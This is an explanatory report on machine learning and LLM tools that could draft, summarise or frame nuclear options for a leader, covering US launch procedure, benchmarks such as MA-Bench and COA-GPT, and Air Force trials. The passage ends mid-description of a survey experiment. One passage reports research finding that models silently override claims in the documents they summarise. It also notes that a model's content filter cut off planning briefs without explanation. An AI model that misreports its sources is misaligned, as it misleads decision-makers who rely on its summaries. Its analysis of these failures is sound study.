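# Machine learning tools for presenting options and inferring intentions in nuclear crises

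## How a nuclear decision is made and where software could advise

A head of government with authority to order the use of nuclear weapons (the leader) makes that decision using material that other people have prepared. Military staff draft the plans, and intelligence analysts estimate what the opposing state and its leadership (the adversary) intend to do. A few senior advisers then condense both into something the leader can absorb and act on. Machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer, could do some of this preparatory work. A program could draft and summarise the plans, estimate the adversary's intentions, or infer from the leader's questions what the leader wants to achieve.

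These tools leave the decision to use nuclear weapons with a human leader but change what the leader reads and hears beforehand. Their effects therefore depend on how the advice reaches the leader, who gives it and how much time there is. Public sources describe the American procedure in the most detail.

### From warning to order

In the United States, the president alone has the authority to order a nuclear launch. The Congressional Research Service, which prepares briefings for Congress, attributes this authority to the president's constitutional role as commander in chief and notes that neither the military nor Congress can overrule a launch order. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* adds that the president need not consult anyone.

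General John Hyten told a confirmation hearing that his job as head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear operations, would be to give advice. General Mark Milley, as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote to Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the chain of command. Officers have a duty to follow only legal orders, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and an amended order more often than to a refusal. So people other than the president influence the decision almost entirely by giving advice.

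*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes a hypothetical first strike on the United States. Satellites with infrared sensors would probably detect the heat of the rockets first, and ground radars would then detect the objects themselves. The American system requires warning from independent sources that rely on different physical effects ("dual phenomenology"), so that a fault in one type of sensor is not mistaken for an attack. Software is already used at this stage to combine the sensor data, and its algorithms have to distinguish real launches from decoys, atmospheric effects and false signals planted in a cyber attack.

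Officials then hold a series of conferences over secure lines. In the early ones, they assess the warning data. If the evidence of a launch grows stronger, a missile attack conference brings in the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Strategic Command and the Pentagon's command centre. A final conference oversees the sending of any order. Each conference follows a script, partly for speed and partly to keep an accurate record of decisions. The advisers give the president an assessment of the attack and explain the options. According to an earlier edition of the same briefing (Congressional Research Service, 2024), it is the commander of Strategic Command who explains the options. If that is how it works in practice, the president relies heavily on one officer's summary.

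Most of the options are prepared before a crisis begins. A military aide who stays close to the president carries a briefcase, the "football", which reportedly holds a book of war plans for certain targets. The president can choose one of these or, if there is time, ask Strategic Command to prepare an alternative. Hays calls the second route adaptive nuclear planning and describes it as a way to get limited strikes, or signals of resolve, that fit the crisis. To give the order, the president proves his identity with codes from a card he carries. The Pentagon and Strategic Command then turn the order into short encrypted messages to the crews.

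The prepared plans may be very different from what the person choosing among them wants. In *A Sobering Duty*, Kos studied each president's experience with this system for the Center for Strategic and International Studies and found that presidents were generally horrified by the existing plans, especially those for total nuclear war. They consulted their advisers but did not always take the advice. Their reaction to the plans is awkward for tool designers, because software that learned from those plans would be learning from documents that presidents tended to recoil from.

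Other nuclear-armed states distribute the authority differently, and Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, treats the choice between individual and group control as an open question for all nine nuclear powers. According to Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, Russia, like the United States, runs a vast, decades-old system under a single decision-maker, while China's system is simpler and newer. India and Pakistan put a body led by the prime minister in charge, so a tool there would advise a committee.

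### Minutes or weeks

Long-range missiles from Russian territory could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines closer to the coast in perhaps half that. Detecting and assessing the attack, conferring, and launching a response must all fit within that time. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts therefore estimate the president would have less than 10 minutes to take in the information, review the options and decide. General Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, has described the system as "designed for speed and decisiveness".

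The ten-minute limit applies only if the president wants to retaliate before the incoming warheads damage American weapons or, more importantly, the means of commanding them. Bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis and missile submarines might well survive an attack on US territory, so a president could decide to wait. Analysts have long disputed whether the option of launching promptly deters an adversary or mainly makes a mistaken launch on a false alarm more likely. Hays notes that Washington deliberately does not disclose which kind of response its plans favour. Outsiders can't say how likely the ten-minute limit is to apply.

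Other routes to nuclear use are much slower. A war in Europe or Asia could last for weeks under the threat of nuclear use, and the United States, which has never ruled out using nuclear weapons first, could consider doing so without the deadline of an incoming missile. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden et al., 2019), a study by the Institute for Defense Analyses that Congress required, separates "highly constrained" windows of a few minutes from "constrained" windows of hours or a few days. According to the study, a president might feel hurried even in the longer windows, for example to deter further nuclear use after an adversary has used one weapon, or to strike the adversary's nuclear forces before it uses them and the chance is lost.

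Software would do different work in these two settings. With only minutes left, almost nothing needs drafting because the plans are already in the book. A tool could at most help sort, condense or display them, and the only questions about the adversary are whether the attack is real, how large it is and what it will hit. Machine learning could have influenced the options themselves only months or years earlier, when staff wrote the plans.

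When a crisis lasts days or weeks, staff have time to write new options, discard them and write others. Hays's scenario begins in such a period. Diplomacy between NATO and Russia has collapsed, Russia has dispersed its mobile missiles, and satellites register ambiguous heat signatures, although nobody has launched anything. Everyone involved would want to know what Moscow intends, and a program that offered an answer would get their attention. In principle, they would also have time to check the answer. A tool that does well in one of these settings may not do well in the other.

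More time alone does not make a decision good. Chambers and colleagues mention bad assumptions, groupthink, information overload and cognitive biases as separate causes of miscalculation, and they regard relief from time pressure only as a means to better decisions. A program that produced twelve well-written options where staff used to produce four would save time but make the overload worse.

### The vocabulary, and three jobs for a program

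American doctrine distinguishes between the authority over nuclear weapons and the machinery through which a president exercises it. Nuclear command and control (NC2) is the exercise of authority and direction over nuclear operations by the president as head of state. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, lists its five functions:

- force management: assigning, training, deploying and maintaining the nuclear forces
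- planning: developing and modifying plans for using the weapons
- situation monitoring: collecting and assessing information on forces, possible targets and events around the world
- decision-making: assessment, review and consultation about nuclear use
- force direction: carrying out decisions to execute or terminate an operation, or to disable or destroy weapons

Hays reproduces a differently worded list of five from the US government's 2022 review of nuclear policy. That list has separate items for warning of an attack and for "presidential decision-making conferencing". A specification should say which list it uses.

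Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, facilities, equipment and communications that let the president exercise authority over nuclear weapons. Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, says the Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and Saltini and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 200 across the armed services.

Decision support is software that gathers, analyses or presents information for a decision-maker. Saltini and colleagues place it between warning and targeting. It combines sensor readings, intelligence reports and live communications into one picture, and lets commanders compare the risks and benefits of several courses of action. Courses of action are the distinct plans that staff give a leader to choose from, such as a limited strike on a single base, a non-nuclear strike on the same base, or holding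 fire and issuing a warning.

The newest candidate for this work is the large language model (LLM), a machine learning model that is trained on text and produces text in answer to a prompt, like the one behind ChatGPT. Earlier decision aids mostly handled signals, maps and numbers, but an LLM can work with the prose used in estimates of intent and written options.

Chambers and colleagues divide any American nuclear decision into assessing the situation, developing and evaluating courses of action, and directing the force. Software could advise on the first two stages, but the third involves transmitting orders and leaves little room for advice.

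The most obvious use for software is drafting and summarising options, which is part of developing courses of action. Summaries are unavoidable at this stage because no president will read a full war plan in a crisis. Chambers and colleagues wanted conferences to convey information succinctly and in a way that "bridges the gap" between military language and that of an elected official. An LLM is well suited to that sort of translation, but it would also have considerable influence over what is left out.

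Situation assessment includes estimating what the adversary intends to do. Sensors can show that missile launchers have left their garrisons, but not whether the adversary moved them to prepare an attack, to protect them from one, or to send a signal. The sensible courses of action differ in each case.

The least familiar job is inferring what the leader wants. A president who asks for "something smaller" could mean smaller in yield, in expected deaths, in the number of targets, or in the risk of retaliation. Staff have to guess, and a program that drafts options would too, even if its designers didn't think of it as guessing. Chambers and colleagues make a related proposal, a handbook for nuclear crises that would, among other things, tailor the process to a particular president's preferences. People could write that handbook in peacetime, and the president would have more chance to correct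 it than to correct a program's inferences during a crisis.

The same study recommended better tools for presenting critical information to a president, as a complement to the voice conference. It came out in 2019, so the demand for decision support began before LLMs were a serious option.

### What is in use and what is planned

Older kinds of AI have been part of nuclear systems for decades. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe the AI used in NC3 so far as narrow, meaning that each program is built for one bounded job, such as recognising a launch or predicting equipment failure. Their most concrete example is Pathfinder, a system at NORAD, the command that watches for air and missile attack on North America. Pathfinder combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors that used to be kept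 in separate systems, so operators can assess threats faster. As they describe it, Pathfinder helps people detect threats but does not draft options or judge intent.

In written testimony of March 2025, General Anthony Cotton, then commander of Strategic Command, said the command would use AI and machine learning "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", with a human in the loop for decisions on nuclear use. Mishra and Reiner quote the passage in full and contrast it with the government's 2018 nuclear review, which promised new technology for displaying and analysing information for the president but did not mention AI. Cotton also wrote that he needed data scientists and saw opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting" AI in nuclear systems. This wording implies that adoption was unfinished, so the testimony is good evidence that the command intends to use AI but rather weak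 evidence that it already does.

His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, addressed a defence intelligence conference in Tampa in August 2026. Breaking Defense's *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says* (2026) leads with his warning that control of information may come to matter as much as control of terrain. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports his remarks on AI. Correll said that AI could supply decision-support tools and wargaming systems that model missions quickly for leaders, and could flag signs of change long before a human analyst would. He also said that it would not replace humans for key decisions, and that the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in integrating and deploying new technology. This is again a statement of direction, and he seems to think progress is too slow.

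When War on the Rocks (2026) asked Paul Scharre and Michael Depp to revisit their 2024 writing on AI and nuclear stability, they judged that nuclear operations were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Department of Defense. Some work continues, such as AI for the cybersecurity of NC3, but the department is focusing on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office functions. They add that the Pentagon has used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for recent operations in Iran.

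Beyond this, the evidence is inferential. Saltini and colleagues think it "highly likely" that integration of cutting-edge AI into NC3 is already under way, based on Strategic Command's statements about its priorities and on two partnerships. OpenAI has arranged for cleared researchers at three national laboratories to test its reasoning models, including on nuclear scenarios. Anthropic has a classified collaboration with the Department of Energy and its nuclear security agency to evaluate how its model Claude performs in the nuclear domain and what risks it poses there. Neither partnership has much to do with advising a president, because a country that kept LLMs out of NC3 altogether could still use them for research in a weapons laboratory and evaluate their risks.

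Shanahan wrote in September 2025, two months after Saltini and colleagues, that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. This is hard to reconcile with Cotton's testimony, which Shanahan quotes, or with the narrow AI that Mishra and Reiner find already in NC3. Some of the disagreement is probably about what counts as AI. Mishra and Reiner include rule-based programs that recognise a missile launch, while Shanahan seems to have newer systems in mind. Even so, Correll's remarks make Shanahan's claim look too strong, at least about American intentions.

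An LLM that drafts nuclear options for a president or estimates an adversary's intentions is therefore a plausible next step, but no public document shows that one exists. The lack of documents offers limited reassurance, because a working tool would very likely be classified. Hays points out that even the rules for certifying NC3 systems are classified.

### Advice that arrives from outside the nuclear system

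The "back seat" that Scharre and Depp describe is less reassuring than it sounds, because the front-seat uses, planning and intelligence analysis, supply much of what nuclear advisers know. For this reason, Shanahan warns that a government may watch AI carefully inside NC3 and still let it shape nuclear decisions through neighbouring systems: surveillance sensors, conventional weapons, information networks, and the decision support that ordinary commands use. His examples are the image-recognition models of Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme begun in 2017, and LLMs that staff use to scope a problem or analyse a mission. Nuclear advisers may not know that such tools have influenced their understanding of events.

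An LLM's error could reach the president even if nobody in the nuclear chain of command used AI and nobody broke a rule. In a hypothetical case, an analyst in a regional command has forty reports on troop movements and asks an LLM for a one-page summary. The model omits a report that two of the missile units had a scheduled exercise. The summary goes into the command's daily assessment, which a second office condenses for Washington. Three days later, an adviser tells the president that the adversary has dispersed its missiles without any routine explanation.

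Such routes are common because nuclear and conventional systems physically overlap. Saltini and colleagues note that most NC3 systems support both kinds of mission, and Hays describes a satellite network that the government certified for nuclear command but that carries mainly conventional traffic. The number of possible entry points is also growing. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for generative AI (software, including LLMs, that produces text and images), has nearly 2 million users, according to GovCIO Media.

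Formal certification is meant to ensure that equipment introduces no error or ambiguity into nuclear command, and the main warning satellites have passed it. But Hays observes that the Pentagon is deploying newer satellite networks faster than anyone is settling how to certify them, and that these networks may contribute to NC3 without certification. He asks how much weight their lower-quality data should carry beside a certified warning. An LLM-written summary from an intelligence office raises the same problem more severely, because a reader may be unable to tell it from one written by a person.

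Shanahan bases his argument on how the systems connect and does not cite an incident in which this has happened. He also concedes that some of the effects may differ little from those before AI. Human analysts drop reports too, and their omissions go unnoticed just as easily further up the chain. The scale might be new, because many offices relying on the same few models could all make the same omission, and their agreement would look like confirmation. No one seems to have measured how often that happens in intelligence work.

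At a minimum, he wants national security leaders to require explicit disclosure of any generative AI used in assessments that support the development of nuclear courses of action. He also wants studies of how AI in conventional systems could influence nuclear advice, begun well before a crisis because there may be no time to ask during one. The difficulty in drafting a disclosure rule is deciding how far back it should reach. In the invented case, a person wrote the adviser's document using another person's assessment, so a rule that covered only that document would have led to no disclosure.

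## Drafting courses of action and summarising them

Staff who turn a leader's guidance into written options follow roughly the same steps with or without software. They work out what the leader wants, collect the relevant facts and limits, draft candidate plans, discard the bad ones, estimate the consequences of the rest, and condense the result to about a page. An LLM could attempt every step and would write equally fluently at each, but it is much less dependable at some than at others. Anyone specifying a tool should therefore decide separately for each step whether an LLM, a simulation or a person does the work.

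Suppose an adversary has exploded one nuclear weapon over open sea, far from any ship. The president tells advisers, "I want an answer to this, but nothing that starts a general war", and gives them a day.

### Turning guidance into a problem

American joint doctrine requires a step called mission analysis, in which staff state the problem before anyone proposes a solution. They list the tasks, the limits on what the force may do, the known facts, the assumptions they need to proceed, the risks, and what the commander still has to find out before deciding. In the invented case they would have to settle whether a cyber attack or a public demonstration counts as "an answer", and whose consent the president needs. An LLM can draft these lists in seconds, but somebody who can speak to the president has to confirm them, because a mistake in them carries over into every option.

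*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMs on this step. Most of the researchers work for Scale AI, which sells decision-support software to the military. For each of ten invented crises, planning experts wrote a packet of ten to twelve documents, including orders, intelligence summaries and legal annexes. They also wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for a sound brief. Twenty models then produced briefs of up to 3,000 words, at least three for each crisis. The best model met 62% of the requirements.

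The models did worse the more they had to infer. They met 58% of the requirements stated outright in a single document, 49% of those that depended on combining several facts, and 33% of those not stated in any document. They were best at carrying forward constraints (72%) and worst at identifying the information the commander still needed (31%). This makes them poorly suited to presidential guidance, which is short and leaves a lot to ask about.

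In one of the crises, American forces are protecting Cuban civilians while a separate order to plan for regime change awaits a political decision. A good brief has to point out the tension between the two operations and keep them separate, in fact and in appearance, so that rivals cannot call the first a pretext for the second. A model can miss this even if it quotes every document accurately.

The benchmark has no briefs written by human staff, so nobody can say whether 62% is worse than a tired planning team would manage. The grading, done by another LLM, is also somewhat uncertain. Its verdicts matched the majority of four human planners better than the planners matched one another, but the planners agreed only moderately (about 0.43 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

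An incidental finding was that the content filter on Claude Fable 5.1, one of the models tested, cut off every brief on one crisis and four of five on another. The briefs stopped mid-sentence, with no explanation. Material about nuclear strikes seems at least as likely to trigger a filter, so buyers and staff should test for this in peacetime.

Unstated limits also cause trouble. In Wong's *Alexa, Write my OPORD*, a fictional Marine planner's model drafts three options that exceed the unit's authority or extend strikes to the enemy's mainland. Its drafts become usable only after the planners write the limits down, and even then the model confuses "delay", "disrupt" and "destroy", which are different orders. The story is not evidence of how often real models make these mistakes. But staff would need to spell out a limit like a president's "nothing that starts a general war" before a program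 could apply it.

### Retrieving facts and limits

An LLM's memory of its training text is a poor source for the current position of a submarine or the wording of a treaty. Designers therefore usually add a retrieval step, in which software searches an approved library and puts the relevant passages into the prompt. People have to decide what goes into the library and keep it current. If the search misses a passage, the model will generally write a fluent answer without it, and readers won't be able to tell from the answer that anything is missing.

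This seems to have happened in a small Brazilian trial. *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (2026) had fighter pilots rate answers from three models that all drew on the same chapter of an air combat manual. For one question, about the weaknesses of a particular formation, every pilot gave every model the same weak rating. Since changing the model made no difference, the most likely explanation is that the search supplied poor passages. The panel was too small for statistics, but the diagnostic is simple and worth copying. If several models fail on the same question, the retrieval is the first thing to check.

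### Generating candidates

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), from the US Army Research Laboratory, is the best-known early attempt to have an LLM write military plans. It gave a version of GPT-4 extracts from doctrine, a mission, a description of the terrain and a list of the units on both sides. The model returned a named plan with one order for each friendly unit. The plan then ran in a modified version of StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game, where the friendly force had to cross a river, destroy the enemy and take an objective. The force gained ten points for each of its units that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost ten for each of its units that retreated across a bridge or was destroyed.

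Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans for each version of the system and simulated each plan ten times. Even without human comments, the text-only version outscored, on average, programs that earlier researchers had trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error over many simulated battles). The previous best program had trained on 112,000 battles. After two rounds of human comments, the best version's mean score was 3.4% below that of a human expert who played the scenario 15 times.

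These results are weaker than they look. The game is mostly deterministic, so 50 runs amount to little more than five plans. The human comments were the same two instructions every time and told the model which tactics to use, such as sending its aircraft against the enemy's aircraft, so some of the improvement is due to whoever wrote them. COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the other methods. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this is because it gave each unit one order at the start, while the human and the other programs could adjust throughout. That difference makes the comparison a little unfair to COA-GPT.

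The setting is also very different from a nuclear crisis. The enemy was the game's built-in program, which held fixed positions, flew one fixed patrol and fired at whatever came within range. In the invented case, the adversary's reaction is most of the problem, and there is no points table for avoiding a general war. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, warns against relying too heavily on numerical measures, with particular attention to COA-GPT, and recalls the "body count" that Robert McNamara's Pentagon used in Vietnam. A score that awards ten points for each destroyed unit is a similar measure.

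Since 2025, the US Air Force has run more realistic trials in Las Vegas, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). According to Breaking Defense, officials said that in the first trial the tools made decisions seven times faster and produced three times as many valid solutions.

The second, in July 2025, gave six companies and one military team two weeks to build tools that match a weapon to a target. Human staff produced three options in about 16 minutes, and the software produced ten in about eight seconds. But Major General Robert Claude told reporters that not all of the software's options were viable, and Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that he described the errors as subtle. He told The War Zone, in *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, that a tool might propose an infrared-guided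 weapon without taking account of cloud. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* is more positive and describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". But it gives no figure for the humans, and it mentions one tool whose recommendations were valid 70% of the time, which a single adjustment would have raised above 90%.

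The third sprint, in September 2025, is the most relevant because its task was to generate whole courses of action. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force public affairs article, reports that people took about 19 minutes to produce options, 48% of which were "viable and tactically valid". The tools took less than a minute, and the best of them reached 97%. The organisers watched for invented content and saw none.

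Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave most of the caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately put the participants under stress and outside their usual training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same 20 or so pages of background, which the people tended to forget under pressure. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up all of its data beforehand. Generating courses of action was one of 13 steps towards an executable plan, and none of the tools was ready for operational use.

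The comparison also sets the best of several tools against human staff as a whole, and choosing that tool after the results are known overstates the software's performance. The Air Force judged the plans itself, and neither account gives the number of plans behind the percentages.

Published results from later experiments have not filled these gaps. In May 2026 the Air Force linked three functions, including generating courses of action, in one event. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes a captain whose team had needed up to an hour for one tasking and could do five or six with the tool, but it gives no viability figure. Two months later, Ohlund was still saying that "data analysis is ongoing" (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*). Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no speed or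 viability figures for the most recent sprint, but quotes Ohlund as saying that the series is moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems would better test the tools for use in a nuclear crisis.

There is good evidence that software drafts courses of action faster, but the evidence that it drafts better ones comes from one tool in one event, on tactical problems such as planning an airstrike or protecting a drifting ship.

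### Screening the candidates

Fast drafting shifts the work to reviewing the options. Two of the companies in the second sprint each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Nobody could read them all in a crisis. Even if 97% of options were viable and faults were independent, a set of ten would contain at least one unviable option about a quarter of the time.

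Staff commonly ask whether each candidate is feasible, acceptable, distinct and complete. A plan is feasible if the available forces can carry it out in the time allowed. Ordinary software can test much of this, including range, fuel, flight time and whether the weapon works through cloud. A simple rule about weather would have ruled out the infrared example, but someone has to think of the rule first. The Air Force's phrase "viable and tactically valid" seems to cover little beyond feasibility.

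An acceptable plan is worth its likely cost and stays within the law and the leader's limits. An LLM can compare a candidate with written limits and flag conflicts. It can't settle whether striking a radar station would be "an answer" or the start of the general war that the president wants to avoid, so advisers and lawyers have to argue that out, preferably with the president. (Whether models lean towards the more violent candidates is something testers can measure separately.)

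An LLM asked for five options can easily describe the same plan five times under different names, and a hurried reader may mistake the set for a real choice. Plans are distinct only if they differ in what people would do, so a crude check is to list the target, means and timing of each option, along with what the adversary would see happen, and then look for options that match. The number and wording of the remaining options also affect the choice, even when every option is sound.

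A complete plan sets out who does what, when and with what, and how the action ends. In the invented case, it would also have to cover what the president tells the adversary, what happens if the strike fails, and how long the president has to call it off. Software can check that each heading has text under it. But an LLM asked to complete a plan will put plausible text under an empty heading, so a person has to check whether anyone has arranged what the text describes.

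Staff should also keep the rejected options, with the reason for each rejection, because the final page will not show an option that the software wrongly discarded.

### Estimating consequences

A physics simulation can estimate some consequences of a nuclear detonation, such as blast damage and fallout, from the weapon's yield, the height of the burst, the wind and a map of where people live. Analysts can also see how the estimate changes with the wind. An LLM should set up the simulation and report the result along with the simulation's assumptions. It should never supply its own casualty figure, because readers could not tell an invented number from a calculated one by looking at it.

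Simulation is much less help in predicting how the adversary will react. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that few tactical or operational combat models, apart from those built on physics, have ever been adequately validated. It compares the problem with weather forecasting, which is reliable only about a week ahead even though the physical laws are well understood and measurements are plentiful. Human decisions are more complex and harder to observe. No nuclear exchange has ever happened, so there is nothing to check a model of one against.

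They also point out that more data does not remove some kinds of uncertainty. Enough tosses can establish that a coin is fair, but not how it will land next. Similarly, even a perfect study of the adversary's past behaviour could leave the next move uncertain. A tool that prints "73% chance that the adversary stands down" beside an option makes a guess look like a measurement. Staff would do better to report the analysts' range, name those analysts, and state what the range depends on.

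An option often works only if several conditions all hold, so it can be more likely to fail than succeed even when each condition is likely to hold. Suppose analysts estimate an 80% chance that they have located the right site, an 80% chance that the weapons will get through to it, and a 70% chance that the adversary will read the strike as limited. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 45%.

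### Compressing the result to a page

A summary can drop that multiplication. "The strike would destroy the site and the adversary would probably see it as limited" sounds fair, but it turns three uncertain estimates into one confident one. Averaging can also hide disagreement. If one agency puts the chance of retaliation at 30% and another at 70%, a model may write that analysts consider it "about even", a view neither agency holds. The president then doesn't learn the most useful fact in the file, which is that the agencies disagree and presumably have reasons.

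Short summaries tend to drop dissent first, because it usually appears in a footnote or a single paragraph and a summary favours what most of the text says. They weaken caveats almost as easily, turning "moderate confidence, based on one source" into "intelligence indicates". Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues planted traps of this kind, including treating a moderate-confidence attribution as confirmed fact. Models fell for 26% of the traps that the experts rated detrimental and 28% of those they rated critically detrimental, or about four in each brief. The rate rose to 35% where a document had stated the trap plainly.

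Omissions were by far the most common fault. Of almost 32,000 failures to meet a requirement, 60% were outright omissions and only 1.6% involved incorrect or unsupported content. Automated sorting could not classify 28%. The 1.6% figure probably understates how much content was made up, because the grading model was given the experts' requirements but not the source documents. It therefore could not detect made-up details that the requirements did not cover.

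Work that compares summaries with their sources is less reassuring. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) tested models on book-length texts and found that every model frequently invented content. Invented content was especially common in sentences that matched none of the text's key facts, which suggests that readers should be wary of colourful minor details. Larger models were not reliably more accurate. The models were of the GPT-4o generation and newer ones may well invent less, but a buyer should ask for figures on documents as long as those staff would use.

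A model might also correct a document's claims when it should only report them. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) offers a good way to test for this. Nineteen models summarise documents containing a claim that either confirms or opposes what is generally believed, under three prompts, one of which tells the model to report only what the document states. According to the paper's subtitle, alignment training, the later training that shapes a model's conduct, causes models to "silently" override the document. In a crisis, the surprising report may matter most. A tester could write pairs of intelligence reports, one saying what everybody expects of the adversary and one saying the opposite, and compare how often the summaries preserve each claim.

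### Checking claim by claim

Even a very accurate summariser can easily make a mistake on a page with many claims. If a page contains 30 factual claims, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99^30, or about 74%, which leaves about a 26% chance of at least one error. At 97% accuracy per claim, the chance of an error rises to about 60%.

Tracing each claim to its source reduces the risk. First, a person or a program splits the page into separate claims. The sentence "two of the northern base's launchers left on Tuesday, probably for an exercise" has at least four: the number, the base, the day and the judgement about the reason. Software then links each claim to the passage it came from. Finally, a person opens the passage and checks that it supports the claim at the same level of confidence. An LLM can do the splitting and linking, but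 the protection comes from the human check, because an LLM sometimes links a claim to a real passage that doesn't support it.

The benefit depends on how many errors the checker catches. The table below assumes that checking each claim takes two minutes. This is a guess, and anyone planning a real system should replace it with a measurement from a timed trial. The table also assumes that the checker corrects every error caught and adds no new ones.

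| Checking | Chance of at least one wrong claim | Checker's time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 0 minutes |
| All 30 claims, half of errors caught | 14% | 60 minutes |
| All 30 claims, 90% of errors caught | 3% | 60 minutes |
| The ten most important claims, 90% of errors caught | 19% on the page, 1% among those ten | 20 minutes |

Six people working in parallel could check all 30 claims in about ten minutes, if six people with clearance were free and had the sources open. In the invented case, the president has a day, so there is time for an hour of checking. With an attack on the way, the president might have only ten minutes, and only pages that staff had checked in advance would be useful. When the time available is somewhere between the two, the partial check is a sensible compromise, provided that someone other than the summarising model picks the ten claims. Without checking, there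 would be a nearly 10% chance of at least one error in those ten.

A second LLM could do the last stage in seconds, but it might misread the same passages as the first. The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful within the summary. If the model misreads one report that five claims rely on, all five will be wrong. For the same average accuracy, this clustering makes a page with no errors more likely, but the pages that do have errors are worse, because the errors agree with one another and look like corroboration.

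*Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) reports a small test in which four Brazilian analysts and a retrieval tool answered ten questions on doctrine. The analysts scored between 8 and 10 and took 15 to 42 minutes. The tool scored 8 in 7.1 minutes, but it was running in a fast-response mode, and the paper calls the slower standard mode "essential for auditability and verification". Buyers comparing times should ask for the time in the mode that lets staff check the answers.

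Tracing also cannot find what the summariser left out, because it starts from what is on the page. Omissions made up most of the failures that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues counted. Probasco and colleagues open their paper with the story of Croesus, who asked an oracle whether to attack Persia and was told that he would destroy a great empire. He attacked, and the empire he destroyed was his own. A checker tracing the oracle's claim would have passed it, even though it left out which empire would fall.

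To find omissions, a checker has to start from the sources and ask whether each dissent, caveat and limit reached the summary and, if not, who decided to drop it. This is slow. The packets in *MA-Bench* ran from 36,000 to 243,000 characters, perhaps 6,000 to 40,000 words, which would take one person between 25 minutes and nearly three hours to read at 240 words a minute. Staff can save much of that time if the people who write the source documents put their dissents and confidence levels in a fixed place, such as a box at the top, so that a checker can compare the boxes with the summary without reading everything else. Somebody still has to read the full documents to find limits that no writer recognised as important.

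## Choosing which options a leader sees and how they are worded

Whoever compiles a list of options makes part of the leader's decision by choosing which actions the leader compares, which ones appear next to each other, and which facts about each are included. This is true even when the compiler acts in good faith, and it would be as true of an LLM as it has been of military officers. *Nuclear decisionmaking, complexity and emerging and disruptive technologies* (Durkalec, Peczeli and Radzinsky, 2022) uses "context" for factors that change how a leader decides without changing which outcome the leader prefers. Psychologists call it a framing effect when wording or layout alone changes the choice. Leaving out an option changes the substance of the list as well as its presentation.

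### The complaint about the war plan

Soon after Richard Nixon took office in January 1969, a Pentagon briefing showed him and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, that even the smaller options in the nuclear war plan were enormous attacks. In a report to Congress a year later, Nixon asked whether a president under nuclear attack should have no choice except the mass destruction of enemy civilians. Kissinger said at a meeting in 1973 that having killing 80 million people as the only option was "the height of immorality".

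They took about five years to change the list. A Pentagon panel under John Foster worked out smaller strikes, Nixon signed a directive calling for them in January 1974 (National Security Decision Memorandum 242), and a revised war plan took effect in 1976. These limited nuclear options were meant to let a president answer a small attack with a small one and leave the adversary something to lose by going further.

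A "limited" nuclear option could mean strikes of very different sizes. In *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), Fred Kaplan describes Kissinger asking for a limited option in case the Soviet Union invaded Iran. The military first offered a strike with nearly 200 weapons, which appalled him, and then one with a handful, which he thought too weak to matter.

Critics of the new policy objected that a president who had small nuclear options would be more likely to use one. Survey experiments have since measured a similar effect.

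### Which options, and how many

Most of these experiments use a story that Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino devised for a study published in 2017. In it, the United States is fighting a ground war against Iran that it expects to win after losing another 20,000 troops. It could end the war at once by dropping a nuclear weapon on an Iranian city. According to Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*, about 56% of respondents approved of a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48% approved of one that would kill two million.

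In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), Slovic, Peterson, McDermott and colleagues used the same story to test how changing the list of options affects people's choices. They surveyed 2,957 American adults online in the autumn of 2024, with nearly equal numbers of men and women, and of Republicans and Democrats. Each person first chose between continuing the ground war and launching one nuclear strike. Half were told the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and the other half were told it would kill two million. Later in the survey, everyone read that the military had revised its plan, and chose again from a list with the ground war and both strikes.

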